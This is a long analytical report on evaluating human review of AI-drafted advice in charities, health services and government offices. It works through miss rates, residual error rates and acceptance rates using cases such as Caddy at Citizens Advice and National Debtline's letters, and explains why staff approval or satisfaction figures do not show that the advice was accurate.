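# Measuring accuracy and harm when staff review AI-drafted advice

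## How reviewed AI drafting works and what there is to measure

Advice charities, benefits offices, debt helplines and clinics answer questions on which a person's income, home or health can depend, often with too few experienced staff to meet demand. Some now use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft answers. A staff member checks each draft before it reaches the person who asked, because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Evaluators of such a service need to find out how often people still get wrong advice despite the check, and how much it harms them.

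In this report, the *client* is the person who asks for advice and may act on it, and the *adviser* is the staff member or volunteer who deals with the client. The *draft* is the text the system produces, before anyone has checked it. The *reviewer* is the person who checks the draft, either a supervisor or the adviser, depending on the service. The *final answer* is what the client hears or receives, which can differ from the draft even when the reviewer changed nothing.

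### One question through Caddy

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, the network of local charities that gives free advice in England and Wales. The network's branches in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed the prototype with the Incubator for AI, a UK government unit, and introduced it at two centres in Greater Manchester, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* (2024). A year later, UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reported that it was in use at six local offices.

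In an invented but ordinary case, a woman brings one of those offices a six-week-old letter in which the Department for Work and Pensions turns down her claim for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. She spent most of the six weeks in hospital and wants to know whether she can still challenge the decision. She has missed the normal one-month limit for asking the department to look again. But the department can accept a late request up to thirteen months after the decision if the person has a good reason, and a long hospital stay is the sort of reason it accepts. An answer that gave only the one-month limit would read well but wrongly imply that she was too late.

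Her adviser is a trainee who does not know the rule on late requests. Before Caddy, the trainee would have messaged a supervisor, who would have picked out the legal issues and suggested what to do. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, a write-up of a March 2025 webinar, describes this process. Supervisors received more of these messages than they could handle, and clients waited.

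With Caddy, the trainee types the question into the chat program the office already uses. Caddy then searches a short list of approved sources. *Building Caddy*, a summary by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) of a talk by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, names GOV.UK (the government's website) and AdviserNet (Citizens Advice's own reference material). In this method, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, software finds the passages that look most relevant to the question and passes them to a language model (Anthropic's Claude, as of March 2025), which uses them to write an answer. Caddy returns a draft with links to the source pages.

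A supervisor reviews the draft before the trainee sees any of it. The supervisor can enter edits in a box and click thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, Caddy sends the trainee the response with any context the supervisor added. After a thumbs down, the trainee sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' documentation. The trainee then explains the answer in words the client will understand, and Caddy never communicates with the client directly.

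Restricting the sources limits what the model can draw on, but the draft can still be incomplete. If the search finds the page on the one-month limit but misses the page on late requests, the draft will match its source but leave out information this client needs. The same can happen if the trainee doesn't mention the hospital stay in the question, because the supervisor also works from the question the trainee typed.

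When someone at the SCVO session suggested that the supervisor's check might be unnecessary, Pearson defended it as a safeguard against AI errors. He also said that Caddy fits the accreditation rules for immigration advice because a supervisor inside the accredited organisation validates every response. But supervisors who used to write answers now judge finished ones, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement should have overruled it. Writing about automated decisions in general, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human does not in itself improve outcomes.

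### Who can catch an error

In Caddy's workflow, two people can stop a wrong draft. The supervisor knows the rules but has not met the client. The trainee has met the client and may remember the hospital, but receives a text that a senior colleague has already approved and is in a weak position to question it. Sources describe the reviewers differently. DSIT, the ministry that houses the Incubator, says on its *Caddy* page that both advisers and supervisors validate the content, while according to the developers' documentation only supervisors can approve it.

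In a second arrangement, there is no supervisor, and the person who answers the question reads the draft and decides what to do with it. The Department for Education tried this with a central team of specialists who answer questions about policy guidance from colleagues in the regions (so the "client" here was another official). The digital agency on the project, dxw, reports in *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) that the assistant searched the guidance and pointed to the section behind each answer, and the specialist added what the guidance left out, such as local circumstances. It helps that one person knows both the rules and the case, but nobody else checks the draft, so an error the specialist doesn't know enough to spot will reach the colleague who asked. dxw lists among the conditions for such a tool that its users "will need to recognise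 inaccurate answers", which trainees often cannot do.

Stanford Law School reports that Citizens Advice was nonetheless exploring two changes to Caddy. Experienced advisers would approve its answers themselves in low-risk cases, and advisers could use a bank of vetted answers without a fresh review. Either change would alter who can catch which errors, so an evaluation done before the change would not cover the service after it.

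In the third arrangement, the client receives the reviewed text itself. One example is the Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a pilot according to the official record of December 2025. A staff member pastes in an email from a member of the public, and the tool drafts a reply from the department's briefing packs. The same staff member edits the reply, copies it into a new email, checks it again and sends it. According to the record, a reply took about thirty minutes by the old method and is expected to take about a minute with the tool. Staff spent part of those thirty minutes reading the briefing documents, and a reviewer who has not read them has less to check the draft against. Once the email is sent, the next person who could notice a mistake and write back is the recipient, who asked because they did not know the answer.

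National Debtline, a service of the charity Money Advice Trust, has piloted a letter of this kind. Its clients get a "Confirmation of Advice" letter after a call. In the pilots that Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) describes, a model wrote the letter from the call transcript and the client's record, and the adviser reviewed it by answering four questions:

- whether the letter correctly replayed the advice
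- whether anything was missing
- whether it contained anything it should not
- whether the wording might be inaccurate or confusing

The adviser then graded the letter green (fine to go out), amber (an edit of less than two or three minutes) or red (unsuitable even with a quick edit). The adviser can check the letter against their memory of the call, which a supervisor who was not on the line cannot do. But the first question is about "the advice you gave", so a letter that faithfully repeats wrong advice from the call passes. The client then reads the letter alone, and nobody is there to notice if a sentence confuses them.

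The amount of review may also change between a pilot and a live service. Joseph (2026), the trust's director of strategy, writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that staff must always review the output. The trust's slides from the same month list the level of human oversight in a live service as still to be decided.

### The four outcomes of a review

Whichever arrangement a service uses, a review has four possible outcomes, since the draft is correct or wrong and the reviewer approves or rejects it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat detecting a system's faulty outputs as a problem of *signal detection*, a framework psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. In draft review, the signal is the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes up the same idea and treats the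 overseer's ability to notice the relevant cues as a precondition. A badly designed screen, too little time, or poor attention, motivation or training can prevent the overseer from noticing them. In the benefit case, the cue is a missing sentence, which reviewers can notice only if they already know it belongs there.

Suppose reviewers have approved or rejected each of 200 drafts without edits, and independent experts have separately determined which drafts were correct. The counts are invented.

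| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft correct | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Draft wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

Five rates come out of this table.

| Rate | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate | share of all drafts that are wrong before review | 30 of 200, or 15% |
| Miss rate | share of wrong drafts that the reviewer approves | 12 of 30, or 40% |
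| False rejection rate | share of correct drafts that the reviewer rejects | 17 of 170, or 10% |
| Acceptance rate | share of all drafts that the reviewer approves | 165 of 200, or 82.5% |
| Residual error rate | share of approved drafts that are wrong | 12 of 165, or 7.3% |

The miss rate and the residual error rate concern the same 12 drafts and are easy to confuse. The 40% describes the reviewer, who let through 12 of the 30 errors. The 7.3% describes what the reviewer and the system produce together, and it depends on the other rates. Write *d* for the draft error rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then

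residual error rate = *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.765), or 7.3% again. If the same reviewer moves to a harder subject on which 30% of the drafts are wrong, and *m* and *f* stay the same, the residual error rate rises to 16%, although the reviewer is no worse at the job. A service therefore cannot assume that a residual error rate measured on one subject or model version will hold for another.

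Real services don't fit the table exactly. A Caddy supervisor can edit a response and then approve it, and the debt letters have an amber grade, so an acceptance rate means little unless the source states whether edited drafts count as approved. An edit can fix an error or add one, so somebody has to score the text both before and after editing. The residual error rate excludes rejected drafts, but the 35 clients whose drafts were rejected still need answers, and those answers can also be wrong.

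A service can fill in the table's columns more easily than its rows. It records every button press, so it already has the column totals, and the 80% that DSIT gives for Caddy is a figure of this sort. To fill in the rows, someone other than the reviewer must establish the *reference answer*, the one that independent experts agree is correct for that client's facts on that date. Without it, nobody can divide the 165 approvals into 153 and 12.

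### From an approved draft to a loss

Suppose the supervisor misses the gap and approves draft advice that the woman is out of time and should make a new claim. She has not lost anything yet, and the outcome can still change at several points.

1. The adviser rewords the answer. A trainee who remembers a similar case may add the missing rule. Equally, a trainee may shorten a correct answer and drop the part that mattered, so that a correct draft turns into a wrong final answer.
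2. The client understands it, misunderstands it or ignores it. Even a correct "you can ask late if you have a good reason" may sound to her like a polite no.
3. The client acts. She may make the new claim, challenge the old decision anyway because her sister once did, or put the letter in a drawer.
4. A loss follows or it does not. If her original claim was weak, the challenge would have failed and the wrong answer cost her little. If it was strong, she loses the payments for the months between the first claim and the new one, unless someone spots the mistake while a late request is still possible.

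When the reviewed text goes out as a letter, the first of these points disappears, along with one chance to repair the advice and one chance to damage it. The others remain. Money Advice Trust acknowledges in its slides that it is assuming a link between the letter and the result ("We assume clarity and next steps drives outcomes"), and it plans to test this assumption on clients. The Centre for Homelessness Impact measures the final result in its randomised trial of a housing-advice chatbot that people use directly. The trial tests whether using the chatbot reduces the number of homelessness duties owed (cases in which a council has a legal duty to help someone who is homeless or about to be), which a count of correct answers would not show.

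### Why accuracy and harm both need a comparison

An expert can judge an answer's accuracy on the day it is given by checking it against the client's facts and the rules in force, but harm to the client may occur months later. *Harm* here means a loss the client suffers that they would not have suffered under the comparison service, such as lost money, a missed deadline or a lost home. Two services with the same residual error rate of 7.3% can cause different amounts of harm if one mostly makes mistakes about which form to use and the other about the deadline for challenging an eviction. A correct answer that arrives after the deadline does not help the client, though an accuracy score would count it as a success. *AI in advice and advocacy*, by Barrett and Beaumont of Citizens Advice, describes a service "where poor advice can have significant consequences for the people we help". How serious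 those consequences are depends on which advice was poor and who received it.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, similarly distinguishes technical testing from impact evaluation. Testing a system against technical benchmarks is necessary, but an impact evaluation examines what changed because of the system, which requires a different approach and wider evidence. The guidance also tells evaluators to document precisely what "business as usual" consists of before the new system is introduced.

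Accuracy needs to be compared with that of advice given without AI because people make mistakes too. Whether 7.3% is alarming depends on how often the supervisors were wrong when they answered trainees' messages unaided, and few services will know that unless someone scored the old answers by the same standard. The definition of harm already includes this comparison. The woman who missed a deadline because of a bad draft was harmed by the service only if advice without AI would have prevented her loss.

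Without AI, some people also get advice late or not at all. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a poll of UK adults by AdviceUK, a membership body for advice organisations, found that 31% of those who had looked for free, independent advice had at least one problem for which they got no help, were still waiting, or waited more than a month. In AdviceUK's separate survey of members, 51% of responding organisations had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. Someone with a one-month time limit can lose their case while waiting. If a drafting tool lets an office see more people, some of its clients would otherwise have had no adviser, and a comparison between AI-assisted answers and supervisors' answers leaves them out. For some clients, the realistic alternative to a reviewed draft is an unchecked answer from a general chatbot. In the AdviceUK poll, 35% of adults had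 already used a tool such as ChatGPT for advice or information on a problem with money, benefits, housing or the like.

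## What an acceptance rate shows

According to DSIT, early results from a randomised trial showed that 80% of Caddy's responses were good enough to go "directly to advisors without revisions". UKAuthority, citing a blog post by Andreas Varotsis, head of AI capability at the Incubator, reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Neither source gives the number of drafts supervisors judged or mentions anyone else checking the answers.

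The 80% is the share of drafts that supervisors approved in one arm of the trial, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. Randomisation does not make the figure more reliable. Randomising makes it fair to compare advisers who had Caddy with advisers who did not, but the advisers without Caddy had no drafts for supervisors to approve.

In its write-up, Stanford Law School reports that supervisors approved 80% of the responses and, in the same sentence, that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". It then asks where "the 20% inaccuracy" came from. This account changes DSIT's figure in two ways. It replaces "without revisions" with "approved", which may include drafts that supervisors edited first. It also treats "approved" as "correct", which holds only if supervisors never approve a wrong draft and never reject a correct one.

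Supervisors can approve inaccurate drafts and reject accurate ones. In the benefit case, a supervisor who does not notice that the rule on late requests is missing will approve the draft. A supervisor may also reject a sound draft because it is too long or because they remember an older version of the rule. Stanford's own account mentions that Caddy struggled with vague questions. A draft can answer a vague question correctly as typed and still be no use to the client, and a supervisor would be right to reject it even though the answer was accurate.

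### How different services reach 80%

The acceptance rate *A* depends on the draft error rate *d*, the miss rate *m* and the false rejection rate *f*. It adds the correct drafts that the reviewer approves to the wrong ones that she misses:

*A* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*.

Take three invented services that each produce 2,000 drafts.

| Reviewers | Draft error rate | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Approved | Wrong among the approved | Residual error rate |
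|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1,600 | 0 | 0% |
| Hurried | 30% | 50% | 7% | 1,602 | 300 | 18.7% |
| Fussy | 5% | 60% | 19% | 1,599 | 60 | 3.75% |

All three could truthfully publish "80% approved". The flawless reviewers approve no wrong drafts, while almost one in five of the drafts the hurried reviewers approve is wrong. The fussy reviewers are the worst of the three at catching errors, but their system makes so few that they approve few wrong drafts, and most of the drafts they reject are fine.

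The 80% acceptance rate is not enough to calculate the residual error rate, because the formula has three unknowns and the published figure gives only one equation. Nor does the figure set a useful limit on the error rate. A service whose drafts were nearly all wrong could report 80% if its reviewers approved most of what they saw.

A service that knew two of the unknowns could work out the third. If it had tested its reviewers and knew *m* and *f*, it could rearrange the formula to

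*d* = (1 − *f* − *A*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

For the hurried reviewers, this gives (0.93 − 0.801) / (0.93 − 0.50), or 30%, which is the correct value. The method fails when reviewers barely distinguish good drafts from bad, because the denominator is then close to zero and a small error in any input causes a large error in the result. It also assumes that reviewers treat live drafts the way they treated the test drafts.

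The claim "correct 8 out of 10 times" could still be right by luck, because the acceptance rate equals the share of correct drafts whenever the number of wrong drafts approved equals the number of correct drafts rejected. Suppose 400 of 2,000 drafts are wrong, and reviewers approve 200 of those and reject 200 of the 1,600 correct drafts. They have approved 1,600 drafts, or 80%, and 80% of all the drafts are correct. But one in eight approved drafts is wrong, and an adviser who receives a wrong one cannot tell.

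Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. Suppose the flawless service's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%. A new model may have halved the draft error rate, with every approved draft still correct. Or the drafts may be unchanged and the reviewers, after months of mostly good ones, now approve half of the wrong ones, so that 11% of approved drafts are wrong. The rate can also stay flat when draft quality changes. In an experiment described in the section on testing reviewers, caseworkers' agreement with a chatbot did not vary with the chatbot's quality.

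The ambiguity matters for Caddy because a newer, higher figure is in circulation. *Building better frontline services*, an archived government page on the Incubator's tools, reports that Caddy supports over 40 Citizens Advice offices and has "a 90% approval rating from advisers". This rating isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80%, which came from supervisors' review. The page does not define the rating, so it could as easily be a satisfaction score as a share of drafts. The same page describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", whereas Stanford Law School listed supervisor review of every response among the project's core principles. If supervisors now see only some of the drafts, an acceptance rate covers only those and depends on the rule that selects them.

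### Letters that advisers rated ready to send

Some services grade drafts by how much editing they need instead of recording only whether staff accept them. Joseph reports that the model wrote over 500 letters in National Debtline's two pilots. Over 45% "were ready to send to clients without changes", and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These are advisers' ratings, so the 45% is the share they judged fit to send, which may differ from the share actually sent.

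Money Advice Trust's slides, *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026), describe two pilots with twenty advisers in each. The advisers reviewed 191 letters in the first pilot and 370 in the second, and answered the same four questions each time.

| What the adviser found | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not correctly replayed | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Something missing | 13.2% | 13.2% |
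| Something included that should not be | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Wording possibly inaccurate or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No problem on any of the four | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Between the pilots the developers refined the model, and advisers reported fewer misreported points and much less unwanted material. They reported missing advice exactly as often as before. A missing point is the kind of fault that matters in the benefit case, and nobody could learn from the headline that it had not budged. (As with any acceptance rate, some of the improvement may lie in the advisers, who could have grown more tolerant.)

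On the traffic-light question, advisers graded 48.1% of letters green and 7.3% red, leaving 44.6% amber, meaning they needed a quick edit. Joseph's percentages are slightly different. The trust could have reached his figures by counting the 46.2% of letters with no reported problem as ready to send, and the rest of the non-red letters as needing a quick edit. The slides do not show the calculation, so this is a guess, but if it is right, the headline combines two different measures.

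Comparing the red grades with the answers to the first question reveals a more serious problem. Advisers found that 18.9% of letters in the second pilot misreported the advice, but they graded only 7.3% of letters red. So at least 11.6% of letters misreported the advice and still earned a green or amber grade. The slides do not specify which pilot the grades come from. The first pilot had more misreported letters, so if the grades include it, the minimum is higher. Some of these errors were surely trivial. But an adviser can replace a wrong date in ten seconds, even if it would have done serious damage uncorrected, and the amber grade measures only how long the repair takes.

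The trust does not seem to be reading too much into its results. Money Advice Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) calls them encouraging and promises "a considered and cautious approach" to further development. One of the open questions on the slides is "How good is good enough?", which cannot be answered from the share of green letters.

### Edits for tone and edits for error

An evaluator needs to know whether an edit corrected the advice or only improved how it sounds. One test is to imagine a client following each version. The edit corrected an error if she would miss a deadline, claim the wrong benefit or take the wrong dose by following the draft but not the edited text. If she would do the same thing either way, the edit only changed the tone.

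Some edits fall in between, such as rewording an accurate sentence that is so badly written that most clients would misread it. The trust's fourth question covers grammar, inaccuracy and confusion together, so readers can't tell from the answers whether the problem was a sentence like that or a misplaced comma. An edit can also add an error, so someone with a reference answer has to judge both the draft and the edited version.

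A patient wrote to a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, about norovirus and a stool sample. The AI draft confirmed that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised sending the sample after that. The doctor added sympathy at the start and "Get well soon!" at the end, identified the test as one for calprotectin, a protein that indicates inflammation in the gut, and advised waiting four weeks. Most of the added words offer warmth or explanation, and only the change from three weeks to four, a single numeral, alters what the patient does. The published example does not show whether three weeks was wrong or the doctor was simply being careful.

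### Counting the words that survive

That exchange comes from *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 doctors in 14 specialties over 16 weeks in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted a reply to each patient message, and the doctor chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank page. Doctors started from the draft in 58% of the 919 replies they sent.

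Doctors who chose a draft could still delete all of it, so the researchers also compared each draft with the message sent, using two scores from research on machine translation and summarisation. ROUGE-1, as they interpret it, is the share of the draft's words that reappear in the final message. BLEU-1 is closer to the reverse and measures how much of one text consists of words found in the other. Both compare single words and ignore their order and meaning. The researchers counted a draft as substantially used when BLEU-1 reached 10%, and 227 replies met that threshold. That is 43% of the replies that began with a draft but only a quarter of all replies, well below the 58% in the headline. The number of "used" drafts also depends heavily on the choice of score, since the 302 replies below the BLEU-1 threshold still had a median ROUGE-1 of 58%.

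Word overlap also doesn't distinguish changes in tone from corrections of errors. Suppose a draft in the benefit case contains the sentence "You must ask within one month of the date on the letter." A reviewer who knows the client was in hospital changes "one month" to "thirteen months", the outer limit for a late request. Ten of the draft's twelve words survive, an overlap of 83%, and the client now knows that she is still in time. A second reviewer instead writes, "I'm sorry you have been so unwell. The deadline is a month from the date of the decision letter." Only seven of the twelve words survive, an overlap of 58%, so this counts as the larger edit, although it leaves the error in place and the client still believes she is too late.

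The Groningen researchers acknowledge that their scores miss synonyms and paraphrases. Their abstract infers "safe use", but nobody graded the replies that patients received. Clinicians had commented on correctness while the hospital was developing its instructions to the model, and six doctors had tested the finished version in a dummy system, but neither review gives an error rate for the 919 replies.

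Doctors may also discard a draft that isn't wrong. To stay outside the European rules on medical devices, the hospital had told the model not to give medical advice, so it may often have answered medical questions with something harmless but empty. Use of the drafts also varied by specialty. Doctors in orthopaedics started from the draft every time and those in oncology 21% of the time, although the model had the same instructions for both. Cancer patients may ask things that no generic draft can answer, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the oncology drafts were wrong more often.

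The study is more convincing on time. Doctors who kept at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message in total, against 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They spent less time writing but 19 seconds longer reading before they began. Much of the checking probably happens in those 19 seconds, so trimming them could mean less checking.

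### Comparing drafts with what a clinician would have written

Editing can also be estimated without a record of edits. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), at Dartmouth College and its associated health system in the United States, compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. They split the clinician's reply into sentences and used a language model trained for the purpose to check whether the draft contained the content of each one. Sentences from the clinician's reply that have no match in the draft count as additions an editor would have to make, and leftover sentences in the draft count as deletions. The score combines the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers with the share of the draft that could stay, using an average that is low if either share is low. A score of 1 would mean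 no editing.

In this study, the researchers compared AI drafts with replies written by clinicians, but no clinician edited a draft. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what good replies contain, scored 0.26 against replies that clinicians wrote for the study. The researchers take this to mean about a quarter less editing. When they compared drafts from three small models with 300 replies that clinicians had sent to patients, the best average score was 0.15. They suggest that real replies are hurried, full of stock paragraphs, and dependent on patient information the models weren't given.

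The score of 0.26 measures how closely a draft matches one clinician's habits, so it is not a sign of very low accuracy. When the team used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another, the average score was 0.24. By this measure, experienced clinicians answering the same message would have to rewrite most of each other's work. Yet both replies may be right, as when one asks about fever and recent changes of medicine and another tells the patient to book an appointment. The score is a reasonable guide to how much typing remains, but it doesn't reliably show whether the draft would have misled the patient.

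The breakdown by content is more useful to an evaluator. Models without special guidance expressed empathy in 94% of drafts, compared with 85% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, and the physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Omitting such a question can do more harm than clumsy wording throughout a draft, but the score counts the question as one added sentence.

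The release also contains a version of Stanford's mistake. Seegmiller and colleagues report that adapting the models improved drafting performance by 33%, meaning that the drafts more closely matched what clinicians wrote, but the release calls this a 33% improvement in "accuracy". The release also opens with the claim that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but says near the end that measuring the time they actually spend is future work.

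*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) suggests that editing effort does not always reflect correctness. Clinicians rated drafts for 51 patient messages at a cancer clinic. They preferred drafts from two systems that the institution ran itself to those from its Epic records software, and thought the preferred drafts would need less editing. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness. An institution that tracked only editing effort would have seen a clear improvement and might well have credited it to fewer errors. However, the difference in completeness may include serious errors, since an omission can be the most dangerous kind, and a study of 51 messages can only be suggestive.

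### What these figures are good for

Acceptance rates and edit measures are still useful. They cost almost nothing to collect because the software already keeps the records. They also cover every reviewed draft, week after week, which no panel of experts can do.

An acceptance rate shows whether the tool is usable and how much work it leaves for staff. If supervisors reject 20 of every 100 drafts, somebody has to write 20 answers from scratch, in addition to the time spent reading the rejected drafts. A service whose reviewers reject half the drafts has a problem even if every draft was correct. A low acceptance rate is therefore a good reason to pause and investigate, but a high one is a much weaker reason to continue, because careless reviewers would also accept most drafts.

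Acceptance rates can also reveal a sudden change. Suppose an office reviews 200 drafts a week and usually approves 80%. If nothing about the service changed, the weekly figure would still vary by chance, staying between about 74% and 86% in most weeks. A drop to 65% is far outside that range, and its cause is worth finding the same day. GOV.UK may have reorganised its pages and the search no longer finds them, the supplier may have switched to a new model, or a new supervisor may have stricter standards. Breaking the rate down by subject and by reviewer helps to distinguish these causes. If two supervisors receive a similar mix of questions and one approves 95% while the other approves 70%, the office needs to talk to at least one of them about how they review drafts.

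A drop in the acceptance rate can reveal only errors that reviewers recognise. If a benefit rule changes and the source pages have not been updated and supervisors have not learned of the change, the drafts immediately become wrong but the acceptance rate does not change. Clients are also most likely to get bad advice during those weeks, whoever they ask.

### What to report beside an acceptance rate

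A publisher can make the figure far more useful with information it mostly has already. The essentials are the number of drafts and reviewers, the dates, the subjects, the version of the model, and whether "approved" includes edited drafts. Drafts that nobody reviewed need a line of their own, because a service that quietly leaves them out of the total can report a higher rate. A statement for an invented service might read:

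From March to April, 11 supervisors reviewed 1,240 drafts on benefits and housing. They approved 71% as written and 12% after editing, and rejected 14%. They did not reach the remaining 3% in time. In a third of the edited drafts, the edit changed what the client was advised to do. Individual supervisors' approval rates, including edited drafts, ranged from 68% to 94%.

From these figures a reader can work out the workload and see that about 4% of the drafts contained an error that a supervisor found, repaired and approved. The spread between supervisors suggests that they may not be applying the same standard. Listing the edited drafts also makes it harder to misread "71% as written" as "71% correct".

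The statement still leaves out the errors that supervisors did not notice. To estimate this residual error rate, a service has to have someone else score a random sample of the approved drafts. Scoring a smaller sample of the rejected drafts would show how often supervisors discard good work.

The Incubator has published results of this kind for another project, Medguard, a study of whether AI could find dangerous combinations of medicines in NHS records. According to *Building better frontline services*, experts reviewed 277 cases from the study. The system detected every known prescribing issue, but it also raised false alarms in 17% of patients, and it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases.

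## What staff confidence and satisfaction show

UKAuthority reports that advisers who used Caddy in its trial were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident giving advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's issue. DSIT's page describes the first result as something advisers "report", but gives the second as "1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues", which makes an adviser's opinion look like an outcome for the client.

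In the benefit case, a trainee who wrongly tells the woman that she is out of time and should make a new claim has given her a clear next step, and can honestly record the issue as resolved. The wrong answer would therefore raise the resolution rate, because a trainee without Caddy who promises to check and ring back can't yet record the issue as resolved.

Neither account gives the percentages behind the ratios. "More than twice as likely" could mean a rise from 10% to 21% or from 45% to 95%. The advisers also knew whether they had Caddy. Randomisation does not stop people from answering more generously about a new tool that their managers hope will work.

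*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the Incubator's own scheme, lists "quality" (how accurate a tool's outputs are compared with a person's) separately from "satisfaction" (how users rate their experience). Confidence and self-reported resolution are much closer to satisfaction than to quality.

A far larger evaluation also treats staff satisfaction as evidence of quality. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 3,549 head-office staff, but no frontline staff, and listed "Quality of work improved" among its findings. It based this on two survey results. 73% of users said their work was better, and users rated the quality of their work 0.49 points higher than a comparison group did, on a seven-point scale from "completely dissatisfied" to "completely satisfied". DWP acknowledges that it had no measurements from before the trial and no objective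 measurements, that many users had volunteered, and that people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they think.

### A tool that staff liked and that changed little

Few evaluations both ask staff what they think of a tool and have someone else examine the staff's work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) did both at Colorado's labour department, where adjudicators decide claims for unemployment benefit. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why the job ended, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both of them. Poor questions can lead to a wrong decision, or to another round of letters while the claimant waits for money.

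The AI tool suggested topics to pursue, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift", and drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator picked. The adjudicator could then edit, delete or add questions. The adjudicator therefore both reviewed and used the drafts, though these were questions rather than advice.

Eight adjudicators worked through 200 historical claims from people who had quit their jobs. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator took ten claims a week and alternated between weeks with and without the tool, starting with one or the other at random. Adjudicators work so differently that the only practical way to detect an effect with so few people was to compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool. They produced 788 questionnaires, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator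 left the trial for a promotion.

Six quality reviewers and senior managers then judged which of two questionnaires for the same claim would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written them. They made 1,598 comparisons in all.

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its draft questions very good or excellent. Only half believed that it saved them time.

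The measurements showed no clear improvement with the tool. Adjudicators using it finished a questionnaire 4 seconds sooner on average (p = 0.8, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in five). Some simple claims went faster, but on complex ones they spent the saved time editing. Their questionnaires grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3. Over 750 comparisons, the blind reviewers showed no clear preference for work done with the tool (p = 0.37). That result doesn't rule out a small gain, but it doesn't support the adjudicators' enthusiasm.

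The reviewers also saw the questionnaires that the department had sent when it first handled the claims. They preferred the tool's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the historical version in 31%, although with only 90 comparisons the difference could be due to chance. They also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the historical ones, by 56% to 26%, so the improvement on past practice did not need the tool. An agency without a control group might have stopped at the first comparison, having seen satisfied staff and an apparent improvement on past work.

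Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The participants may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. It may have helped that they had no backlog and that the trial software showed each claim's details in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The trial doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, and all three could also inflate the results of a charity's pilot, where keen volunteers test a tool in time set aside for it.

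The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions and would probably help in a busy office. That is plausible, but nobody tested it on adjudicators under pressure, and the blind reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided work to the model's.

Two adjudicators, who said the tool "often" raised topics they would have missed, may have benefited a good deal from it. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their AI-assisted questionnaires to their unaided ones (p < 0.001). Their work had ranked below their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap closed with it. The researchers suspect that less experienced staff benefit most. This evidence comes from only two people, grouped by what they said after using the tool, so it justifies no more than a further trial with trainees. Survey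 writers can still learn from the finding that the question about missed topics identified the two adjudicators whose work had improved, while everyone gave much the same answer about whether the tool was useful.

The trial had other limits. Managers helped choose the participants, partly for their interest and availability. No claimant received the questionnaires, so the trial could not show whether any decision would have changed. The researchers also had to use a small model, a version of Meta's Llama 3, that could run inside the state's own secure system. A stronger model might have done better.

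### How confidence can rise without accuracy

A trainee who doesn't know a rule can't check an answer against it, so she relies on other signs that the answer is right. Caddy gives her fluent text, links to sources and a supervisor's approval. In the benefit case, the link leads to a real GOV.UK page about the one-month limit, and the supervisor clicked thumbs up. The draft left out the rule on late requests, but the trainee would have seen the same signs if it had been included. The supervisor's approval is some evidence that the answer is right, but how much depends on how often supervisors miss errors.

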